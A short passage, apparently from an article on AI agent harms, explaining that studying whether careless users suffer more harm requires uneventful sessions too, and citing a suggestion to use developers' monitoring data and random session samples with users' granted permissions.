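To find out whether careless users suffer more harm, researchers would also need to study people for whom nothing went wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that AI developers' own monitoring data could show how often a behavior occurs. A random sample of sessions would include the uneventful ones, along with the permissions each user had granted.
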